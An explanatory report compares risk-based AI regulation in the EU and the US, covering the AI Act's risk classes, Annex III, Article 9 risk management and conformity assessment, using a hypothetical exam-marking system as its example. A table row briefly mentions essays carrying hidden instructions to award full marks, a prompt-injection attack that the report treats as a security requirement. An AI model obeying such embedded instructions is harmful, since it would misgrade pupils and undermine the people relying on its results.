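# Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union and the United States

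## What does it mean to regulate AI by risk?

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for activities that could do more harm. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants may run on similar software, but a wrong ranking can leave someone without a livelihood. A risk-based law therefore leaves the spam filter largely alone and puts duties on whoever supplies or uses the ranking program.

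The European Union and the United States both describe their artificial intelligence (AI) policies as risk-based. The EU has a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026 through a second regulation, the AI Omnibus. The US has no general federal law on AI. Its central document is the AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST framework), voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, published in 2023.

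### Likelihood and severity

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, has almost the same definition. Neither text specifies how to combine the two, though the simplest method is to multiply them.

Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes a wrong price in one conversation out of 100, and each error costs a customer €20. The expected harm is 0.01 × €20, or 20 cents per conversation. Now suppose a hospital's triage software overlooks an emergency once in five million uses, and each missed emergency causes harm valued at €1 million. The expected harm is again 20 cents per use.

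Expected risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A rare but extreme harm can therefore have the same expected risk as a common but minor one, though few people would want the same rules for both. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this the blind spot of expected risk, because the calculation can make an extreme harm look minor. They argue that the AI Act in practice puts severity first and treats probability as secondary. Their example is the ban, with exceptions, on police use of live biometric identification in public places, which is based on how serious the intrusion is, not on an estimate of how often it goes wrong.

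The probability of harm also depends on whether one counts a single use or a year of use. If hospitals run the triage software ten million times a year, the chance that it overlooks at least one emergency in that time is about 86 per cent, though the chance in any single use is still one in five million. A supplier that wants a low risk score can choose the per-use figure. It can also collect very little data, because if probability is strictly the observed frequency, a harm that nobody has recorded has a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call these tactics "risk hacking", and they worry about it because the AI Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies concerned.

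Severity is even harder to measure when the harm is to a right. In preparing the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do. Gasiola and colleagues note that an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. They suggest ranking harms from lesser to greater without pricing them. A ranking is enough to sort AI systems into classes, but nobody can meaningfully multiply a rank by a probability, so the arithmetic above illustrates the idea of risk better than it describes what regulators do.

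### The risk management cycle

Organisations had procedures for handling risk long before AI. The best-known general standard is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization publishes as ISO's *Risk management* (2018). It describes a cycle, here applied to an imaginary company that sells software for ranking job applicants:

1. **Identify.** The company lists what could go wrong. The software might mark women down because it learned from years of mostly male hires.
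2. **Estimate** (ISO's word is "analysis"). It tests the software on matched applications to see how often this happens and how much it matters to the people affected.
3. **Evaluate.** It compares the result with criteria that it set beforehand, and decides whether the risk needs action.
4. **Treat.** It retrains the model, or has a recruiter check every rejection, or drops the product.
5. **Monitor.** It follows results after the sale, and starts again when the software or the pool of applicants changes.

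Consultation and record-keeping run alongside all of this. The standard is guidance only, and ISO states that organisations cannot obtain certification against it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. It is rarely zero, and ISO cautions that a control may not have its intended effect. NIST points out that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, and expects suppliers to document it. Neither system defines how much residual risk is too much. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. The AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable in high-risk systems, but according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Where a numerical limit exists, the company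 will usually have set it itself.

Definitions of risk also differ in whose losses count. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's. A company that follows it to the letter could record a discrimination lawsuit as the risk and the discrimination as its cause. The AI Act is about harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which is one reason European standards bodies are writing a separate document. CEN's draft, *AI Risk Management*, keeps the familiar risk management cycle but applies it to those three kinds of harm. NIST adopts ISO's idea that effects can be good or bad, but its list of those who may be harmed extends to communities, society and the environment.

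A more basic objection is that some risks cannot be identified in advance. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, observes that the AI Act and the NIST framework both follow ISO's steps, and that developers of large language models cannot list beforehand everything users will do with them. The process leaves out any risk that nobody has thought of. Monitoring can add new harms to the next round, but only after someone has suffered them. That may be tolerable for a faulty price quotation, but it is a poor way to handle a catastrophe. For catastrophic risks, the commentary proposes that decision-makers weigh the worst case of releasing a system against the worst case of withholding it.

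### Two meanings of "risk-based"

In the law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) compares American and European proposals and distinguishes several models of regulation that all use the language of risk. Two of these models dominate the rules for AI, and they are easy to confuse.

In one model of risk regulation, the regulator sorts activities by how much harm they could do, sets duties for each class, and concentrates inspections on the riskiest. Kaminski traces this model to the Hampton Report, a 2005 British review that urged regulators to focus their effort where risk was greatest. In the other model, the organisation manages its own risks through something like the ISO risk management cycle. The state may encourage this with guidance, the threat of enforcement, or a safe harbour, which protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named practice. When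 the law requires firms to run such a process, scholars call it management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that fixed guardrails are unrealistic for this technology.

The EU's AI Act regulates by risk in two ways. It sorts uses of AI into classes, from prohibited to largely unregulated, and it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to run their own risk management systems. Much of the Act's effect on high-risk systems depends on how suppliers manage risk, because the requirements are broad. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes them as deliberately open-ended. For example, people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the supplier must work out what that means for its product.

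The US federal approach relies mainly on organisations to manage their own risks. An organisation that adopts the NIST framework assesses its AI systems in the setting where they are used and sets its own tolerance for risk. The framework does not list dangerous uses or impose duties. However, federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to their own "high-impact" uses of AI, and the Food and Drug Administration grades some clinical software by risk. No federal authority sorts private uses of AI by risk across the economy.

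Each method has a weakness. Sorting lets companies know in advance which rules apply to them, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a practitioner's comparison, reports a common criticism that the AI Act's classes depend on whether a use appears on a list, and hardly at all on measured harm in context. Kaminski adds the problem of cliff effects, where two nearly identical systems fall on either side of a line and only one is subject to any duties. Self-management can adapt as the context changes, but most of the work stays inside the company, where neither the public nor, often, a regulator can see it. Defenders reply that forced disclosure would make staff less candid about what might go wrong. Kaminski remains sceptical that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf unless they have to answer to someone outside.

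### Before release and after harm

Laws also differ in when they apply. Some require a company to test a product, document it or obtain approval before selling it. Liability law applies after harm, when an injured person can sue and a court may order compensation.

A case that Kaminski describes shows why many scholars want rules of the first kind for AI. A 2019 study in *Science* examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used past medical costs to measure need. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. This reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Patients who were never offered that care had little reason to suspect the software and would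 have struggled to prove in court what it had done, whereas a test before release could have caught the error for all of them at once.

Rules that apply before release rarely compensate people who are harmed. In Kaminski's account, they also tend to assume that the technology will be used and only needs fixing, and they lack the steady correction that lawsuits provide when something goes wrong. The EU and the US both combine these rules with measures that apply after release. The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation in place, and the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) describes monitoring both before and after a product reaches the market. The US has few general rules before release and leaves more to regulators and courts that act afterwards.

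Rules of either kind must specify who is responsible. The AI Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The company that sells the ranking software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to hire cashiers is a deployer. A hospital that builds triage software for its own wards is both a provider and a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home does not have either role.

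The division matters because developers and deployers each know only part of the risk. NIST explains that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, while deployers may not notice that their use creates dangers the developer never considered.

### Two regulatory traditions

The European approach comes from product safety law. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the AI Act for lawyers, Smuha (2025) calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", in the same family as the EU's rules for toys and medical devices. In these laws, the legislature states essential requirements in general terms, and technical standards supply the detail. A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. It may specify the strength of a bolt or, as with ISO 31000, the steps of a procedure.

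European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The standards they adopt in response are called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't must show compliance without that presumption. The provider, or in some cases an outside body, then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the legal requirements. The provider affixes the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and may then sell the product throughout the EU.

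According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act is new in extending this regulatory system from safety to fundamental rights. This is a large step because engineers can agree on the temperature at which a kettle becomes dangerous, but there is no comparable figure for unfair treatment.

The American approach developed from several sources and follows no single design. NIST has long published voluntary standards and guidance, and its AI framework builds on its earlier work on cybersecurity. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 act, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and not specific to any sector. Binding rules come from existing laws, which regulators apply within their fields. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool, and the Federal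 Trade Commission may act against a developer that makes false claims about the tool. Courts hear claims for damages.

Congress has passed little legislation on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found only targeted provisions and no law giving broad authority over AI. Presidents have addressed some of what Congress left open through executive orders, which a successor can revoke, and states have addressed more of it through their own laws. The largest developers have also made voluntary promises, most recently in the White House Accord of September 2026.

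A law can give voluntary guidance some weight in court. Colorado's original AI law would have let companies cite the voluntary NIST framework as part of a legal defence. That defence never became available because, as Dhiman records, the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

### The main instruments

European dates have also changed. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current schedule and the status of the standards. The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks.

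| | Instrument | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Binding in all member states | Applies in part; applies in full from 2 August 2028 |
| EU | AI Omnibus | Binding; amends the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| EU | Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Voluntary; presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites them | One published in October 2026; the rest in preparation |
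| EU | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models | Voluntary; no presumption of compliance | In use |
| US | NIST framework | Voluntary | In use since 2023; under revision |
| US | Executive orders and rules on agencies' own use of AI | Binding on federal agencies | In force; a president can change them |
| US | Existing federal law in particular sectors | Binding within each sector | In force |
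| US | State AI laws | Binding within each state | Differ by state; several still changing |
| US | White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

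## How does the EU decide which uses of AI are risky?

The AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose. For example, software that infers emotions from people's faces is illegal in an office or classroom, but in most other places it is legal and classified as high-risk.

The Act sorts uses of AI into four classes. It prohibits some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves almost everything else alone. The European Commission draws the classes as layers of a pyramid, which is slightly misleading because they can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also meet the transparency requirements. General-purpose models come under separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

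### Prohibited practices

The Commission counts nine prohibited practices:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
2. exploiting people's vulnerabilities
3. social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result
4. predicting whether an individual will commit a crime from a profile of that person alone
5. scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
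6. recognising emotions at work or in education
7. using biometric data to infer protected characteristics, such as religion
8. live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions
9. generating intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth since 2 December 2026. The AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the ninth in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes.

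The new ban also covers systems that were not designed to make the prohibited material. A provider may not market a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Those measures could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Of two image generators with the same abilities, one can therefore be legal and the other banned because only the first has adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material.

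### High-risk systems in regulated products

A system can enter the high-risk class through the EU's product safety laws, which Annex I of the AI Act lists. They cover toys, lifts, medical devices, pressure equipment, cars and aircraft, among other things. The system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of one of these products, or is itself such a product, as some diagnostic software is.
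- The product law requires an outside body to carry out the conformity assessment.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still treat AI safety components in such products as high-risk. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change its product's risk class by choosing a different assessment procedure.

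Much depends on the meaning of "safety component", for which the Act has two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The original text did not define a safety function. The AI Omnibus now limits the term to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance, automate a task or add convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition for high-risk status.

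White & Case expect the clarification to reduce the number of systems classed as high-risk. The reduction may be modest because the test based on failure remains, and the European Commission had already interpreted "safety function" in much the same way in its May draft. In one of the draft's examples, software adjusts the flame in a household gas boiler to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A thermostat that learns a family's routine is not a safety component if a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the energy bill.

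### High-risk uses on the list

The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The table gives examples from the European Commission's draft.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
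| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; marking; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants; managing workers |
| Essential private and public services | Deciding on benefits; scoring credit; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk posed by travellers; helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
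| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

An AI system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list. A school's timetabling software is used in education, for example, but it is not high-risk because the list does not include timetabling. The list is exhaustive, so authorities cannot extend it to similar uses that they consider equally dangerous.

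For most of the high-risk list, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers some control over how their own products are classified, which the European Commission tries to limit in its draft guidelines. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising promotes them. A customer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

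A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by having a person approve each result, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

### The exemptions, and the exception for profiling

Some systems have a listed use but do little that could affect anyone. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare such a system exempt if it meets one of four conditions, which ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* sets out. The examples here are illustrations:

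- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment. A school might use it to see whether a teacher has begun to mark more harshly.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a case file.

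These exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, finances, health or behaviour. Many hiring and lending tools do this, so they remain high-risk even if they play only a minor part in the final decision.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Providers have a considerable incentive to claim an exemption. A 2021 study for the Commission, cited in appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, estimated that a company of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into compliance.

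### Three cases

An AI system that a bank uses to score people applying for personal loans is high-risk because Annex III lists this use. No exemption can apply, because the score is a form of profiling. A system that scores only companies, from their accounts, is not high-risk, because the listed use concerns natural persons (human beings). Under the European Commission's draft, the same applies when a bank checks the finances of an owner who backs a company's loan.

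The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, even in their business dealings. But in one example, a system scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data, and the Commission concludes that the system does not evaluate a natural person.

**A tool that reformats files.** A recruitment agency receives CVs in dozens of layouts and uses AI to copy names, dates and qualifications into a standard table. Recruitment is on the list, but the law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The provider can therefore claim the exemption.

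If the tool also scores the applicants, it profiles them and becomes high-risk. Selling the formatter and the scorer as separate modules would not necessarily keep the formatter exempt, because the European Commission proposes to treat components as a single system when they work together towards a listed use, including AI agents that pass tasks to one another. A formatting module stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

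Suppose a food manufacturer uses AI to adjust the speed of a packing machine and save electricity. Saving electricity is not a safety function. If a fault could do no worse than slow the line, the system is not a safety component and falls outside the high-risk class. If a fault could start the machine while a worker is clearing a jam, the system is a safety component, whatever its provider intended, and it is high-risk if the machine also requires outside assessment.

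The new text is harder to apply to a fault that would wreck the machine without hurting anyone. Although the definition of a safety component still mentions danger to property, the provision that brings dangerous optimisers back into the class mentions only health and safety.

Even a high-risk optimiser in a packing machine will not have to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements directly. The AI Omnibus moved machinery to a section of Annex I for products regulated under their own sector's law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

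### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 deals with the risk that AI will deceive people. As Smuha explains, it covers systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate content must mark the output as artificial. Deployers also have duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

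These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on them only on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers whose generators were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking the output.

All other systems have no duties specific to their class, so a spam filter or a program that recommends films needs no assessment or registration. Providers and deployers must still take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but the AI Omnibus softened this general duty so that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

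### Attempts to classify real systems

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tested the rules on 106 systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It took the systems from a public library of examples covering ten company functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. For each one, appliedAI asked whether the law would regard it as an AI system, whether the law would apply to it, and whether it would be prohibited or high-risk.

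| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

If every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would grow from 18 to 58 per cent of the sample. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some cases were unclear because terms were undefined. For instance, appliedAI could not tell when a system that recommends work to employees becomes one that allocates it.

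These figures do not describe the current law. appliedAI worked from drafts, and the appliedAI Institute, a related non-profit, notes in its *Risk Classification Database* that the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3). The sample also consisted of illustrative examples, which may not represent the AI that companies use. EU institutions suggested to appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could end up as low-risk.

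A larger study followed in 2026. The appliedAI Institute collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and their 2,451 uses of AI. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The Institute could not classify 69 of the startups. It put 25.4 per cent of the other 559 in the high-risk class, 26.3 per cent in the class with transparency duties and 48.3 per cent in the low-risk class. It found no prohibited systems.

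The Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent does not apply to German AI startups. However, the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the Institute counted companies and classified each by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If just 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and these were spread at random, about a quarter of the companies would be high-risk, since 1 − 0.93⁴ is about 0.25. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the real rate is likely to be above 7 per cent, but the result for companies does not show that the Commission was wrong. The Institute also left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would reduce the high-risk share.

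The share of unclear cases was much lower in 2026, at 11 per cent, but the samples and methods differ, so this does not prove that the law has become clearer. Many of the remaining doubts concerned facts that the startups had not published. Others came from the way the law works. The Institute observes, for example, that software that plans shifts based on expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it bases them on the characteristics of individual employees.

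### Have the guidelines settled the doubtful cases?

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, settle some questions, but only provisionally. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them.

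The draft does answer some of the questions from 2023. appliedAI had not known whether to use the definition of "safety component" in the AI Act or the definitions in laws on particular products, such as lifts. The European Commission says that only the AI Act's definition counts. It also says that software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance performs a safety function when it detects wear in safety-related parts.

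appliedAI asked whether an AI system is still a safety component if a separate mechanism would prevent harm when the AI fails. The draft's chapter on products has no explicit rule for this, although the Commission writes that the danger must be more than theoretical. The draft also predates the final text of the AI Omnibus, so its passages on machinery are out of date.

### Should the law use a list or measure the risk?

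The AI Act's list of uses is a rough guide to risk, because it puts a credit model that a small lender uses for furniture loans in the same class as one that decides most of a country's mortgages. Novelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act sorts systems by broad areas of application and lacks a clear method for assessing their risk in concrete situations. They propose building realistic scenarios for each system, using an approach from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

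That approach breaks a risk down into the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available response. For a credit model, an assessor might ask how the model could score applicants wrongly, how many people it scores, how a refusal would harm them, and whether they can appeal to a person at the bank. The assessor would then weigh the risk against the other interests at stake. Under this method, the furniture lender could have lighter duties than the mortgage bank.

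The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A company can read Annex III before it writes any code, and a regulator can check the result without repeating a complex assessment. The 40 per cent of unclear cases in 2023 suggests that the list provides less certainty than this argument implies, but scenarios would leave more to judgement. The company would probably have to build the scenarios itself, since it knows the system best, and it would have a strong incentive to choose mild ones. The "risk hacking" that worries Gasiola and colleagues could then determine whether a company has any serious duties at all.

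The Act already allows some measurement of risk. The exemptions in Article 6(3) exist because a listed use does not always pose a significant risk, and providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of their products. Novelli and colleagues suggest using scenarios for both the exemptions and these assessments. This seems more practical than replacing the list, because the law would still determine which companies must carry out an assessment.

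Defenders of the list can also point out that it can change. The European Commission must review it every year, and can add, change or remove uses without a new law if certain conditions are met. The Commission can also amend the exemptions, but Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended text, shows that these amendments must not lower the overall level of protection.

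The Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area or changing the prohibited practices would require legislation. The AI Omnibus, which banned nudification apps, took eight months from proposal to publication under what White & Case describe as a fast-tracked procedure.

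## What must the provider of a high-risk system do in the EU?

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the harm the system could do, reduce that harm, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act calls this process a risk management system. Articles 10 to 15 add requirements for data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that the system meets all these requirements, in most cases by doing its own assessment.

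Providers do not yet have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, because the AI Omnibus postponed them. The postponement includes the rules for systems that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists under education.

### The Article 9 process, with an example

Software that marks school exams is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. In a hypothetical example, a company sells such software for essays in a school-leaving exam, and an exam board will use it on 100,000 scripts a year, one per pupil. All the figures are invented, but the steps come from the European Commission's edition of *Article 9*.

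The company first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the software poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when the board uses it as intended. The main risk is that a pupil gets too low a grade and could lose a university place as a result. The company suspects that this is more likely to happen to pupils with dyslexia, because the software learned from essays in which good arguments and good spelling usually went together. Article 9 requires providers to consider the effect on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

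Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so the list can leave out other bad consequences. If teachers start to drill pupils in the kind of essay that the software rewards, education suffers, but the company could argue that no change to its product would prevent the drilling.

The company then estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For instance, a board short of examiners might skip the human checks in the instructions.

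The step that requires providers to adopt measures refers only to risks identified under intended use, not to misuse or problems that emerge after release. However, the paragraph on residual risk refers to all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, so the better reading is that providers must deal with misuse as well.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The company compares the software's grades with those that two experienced examiners agreed on, and sets two limits. The software may under-grade no more than 3 per cent of scripts from either group of pupils, and the rates for the two groups may differ by no more than one percentage point. The company tests the software on 10,000 scripts kept out of the training data.

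| Under-graded scripts | Pupils with dyslexia (1,000 scripts) | Other pupils (9,000 scripts) | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70 (7.0%) | 180 (2.0%) | 5.0 points | Fails both limits |
| After redesign | 35 (3.5%) | 189 (2.1%) | 1.4 points | Fails both limits |
| With human checks | 24 (2.4%) | 162 (1.8%) | 0.6 points | Passes both limits |

The first version under-graded 2.5 per cent of all scripts, so it would have met a 3 per cent limit on the overall rate, and the problem is visible only in the separate figures.

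Article 9 also sets the order in which the company must address risks. It must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible. The company therefore retrains the software on more essays by pupils with dyslexia and makes it score content separately from spelling, which halves the error rate for these pupils and slightly raises it for the others. For risks that design cannot eliminate, the company adds controls where appropriate, here by having the software refer scripts to an examiner when a grade is uncertain. Finally, the company gives the board the information it needs and, where appropriate, training, but it cannot use a warning in the manual in place of correcting a flaw that it could have removed through design.

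At the final rates, the software would still under-grade about 1,860 pupils a year, 240 of them with dyslexia. The company must judge whether the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable.

The company found 24 errors in 1,000 scripts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 3.5 per cent, so the true rate could be above the limit. With the same error rate in 4,000 scripts, the interval would have ended at about 2.9 per cent. Article 9 does not specify how certain a provider must be. A company that tests only a few people from a small group can pass by luck.

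The process continues after release. Suppose pupils win unusually many appeals in the first year because a scanner misread their handwriting. The company must evaluate whether this evidence reveals a new risk and, if so, repeat the steps.

### How the other requirements fit in

Articles 10 to 15 set requirements for the system itself. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which means written procedures and clear responsibilities for keeping its products compliant.

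| Article | Subject | What it could mean for the exam software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data | Enough essays by pupils with dyslexia, from schools like those the board serves |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file with the design, the limits, the test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| 12 | Logs | An automatic record of the software's operation, including referrals to examiners |
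| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions that give the error rates and warn about scanned handwriting |
| 14 | Human oversight | Examiners who can understand, overrule and stop the software |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and security | Consistent marking, and resistance to essays containing hidden instructions to award full marks |
| 17 | Quality management | Named staff who handle testing, design changes and complaints |

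If an unacceptable risk remains after the provider has met Articles 10 to 15, Article 9 requires further measures. The risk assessment also affects how much work each of the other requirements involves. For example, if the company finds that its software treats pupils with dyslexia worse, it needs better data on them.

The company cannot compare the two groups unless it knows which pupils have dyslexia, but a diagnosis is health data, and EU law normally restricts its use. The new Article 4a makes an exception, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider may use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data, restrict access, and delete them when it has corrected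 the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but did not add a duty to look for bias.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The exam software passed its test only because examiners, whom the company does not employ, corrected some of its grades. If busy examiners approve whatever the software suggests, the error rate for pupils with dyslexia will rise back towards 3.5 per cent.

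Manufacturers of products such as medical devices may combine these procedures with those required by the safety laws for their products. The AI Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### Who checks the system before release?

For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. In other cases, a notified body does it. This is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. The division in the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 43*.

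| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed biometric system, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Listed biometric system, if suitable standards and specifications do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| All other listed uses, including education, employment and credit | The provider |
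| Product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or medical device | Whoever that law requires, usually a notified body |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale, carries it out instead of a notified body.

In a self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider verifies its quality management system and compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. VDE, a German engineering association, confirms that this procedure does not involve a notified body. The exam company therefore chooses the 3 per cent limit, tests its own software against it and certifies the result, and no outsider has to review the test before pupils receive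 their grades.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. The public can see most entries, but not those for law enforcement and migration.

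A provider needs a new assessment if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, the exam company would need a new assessment if it redesigned its software to mark spoken exams, but not if the software learned from examiners' corrections in a way that the company had planned and documented from the start.

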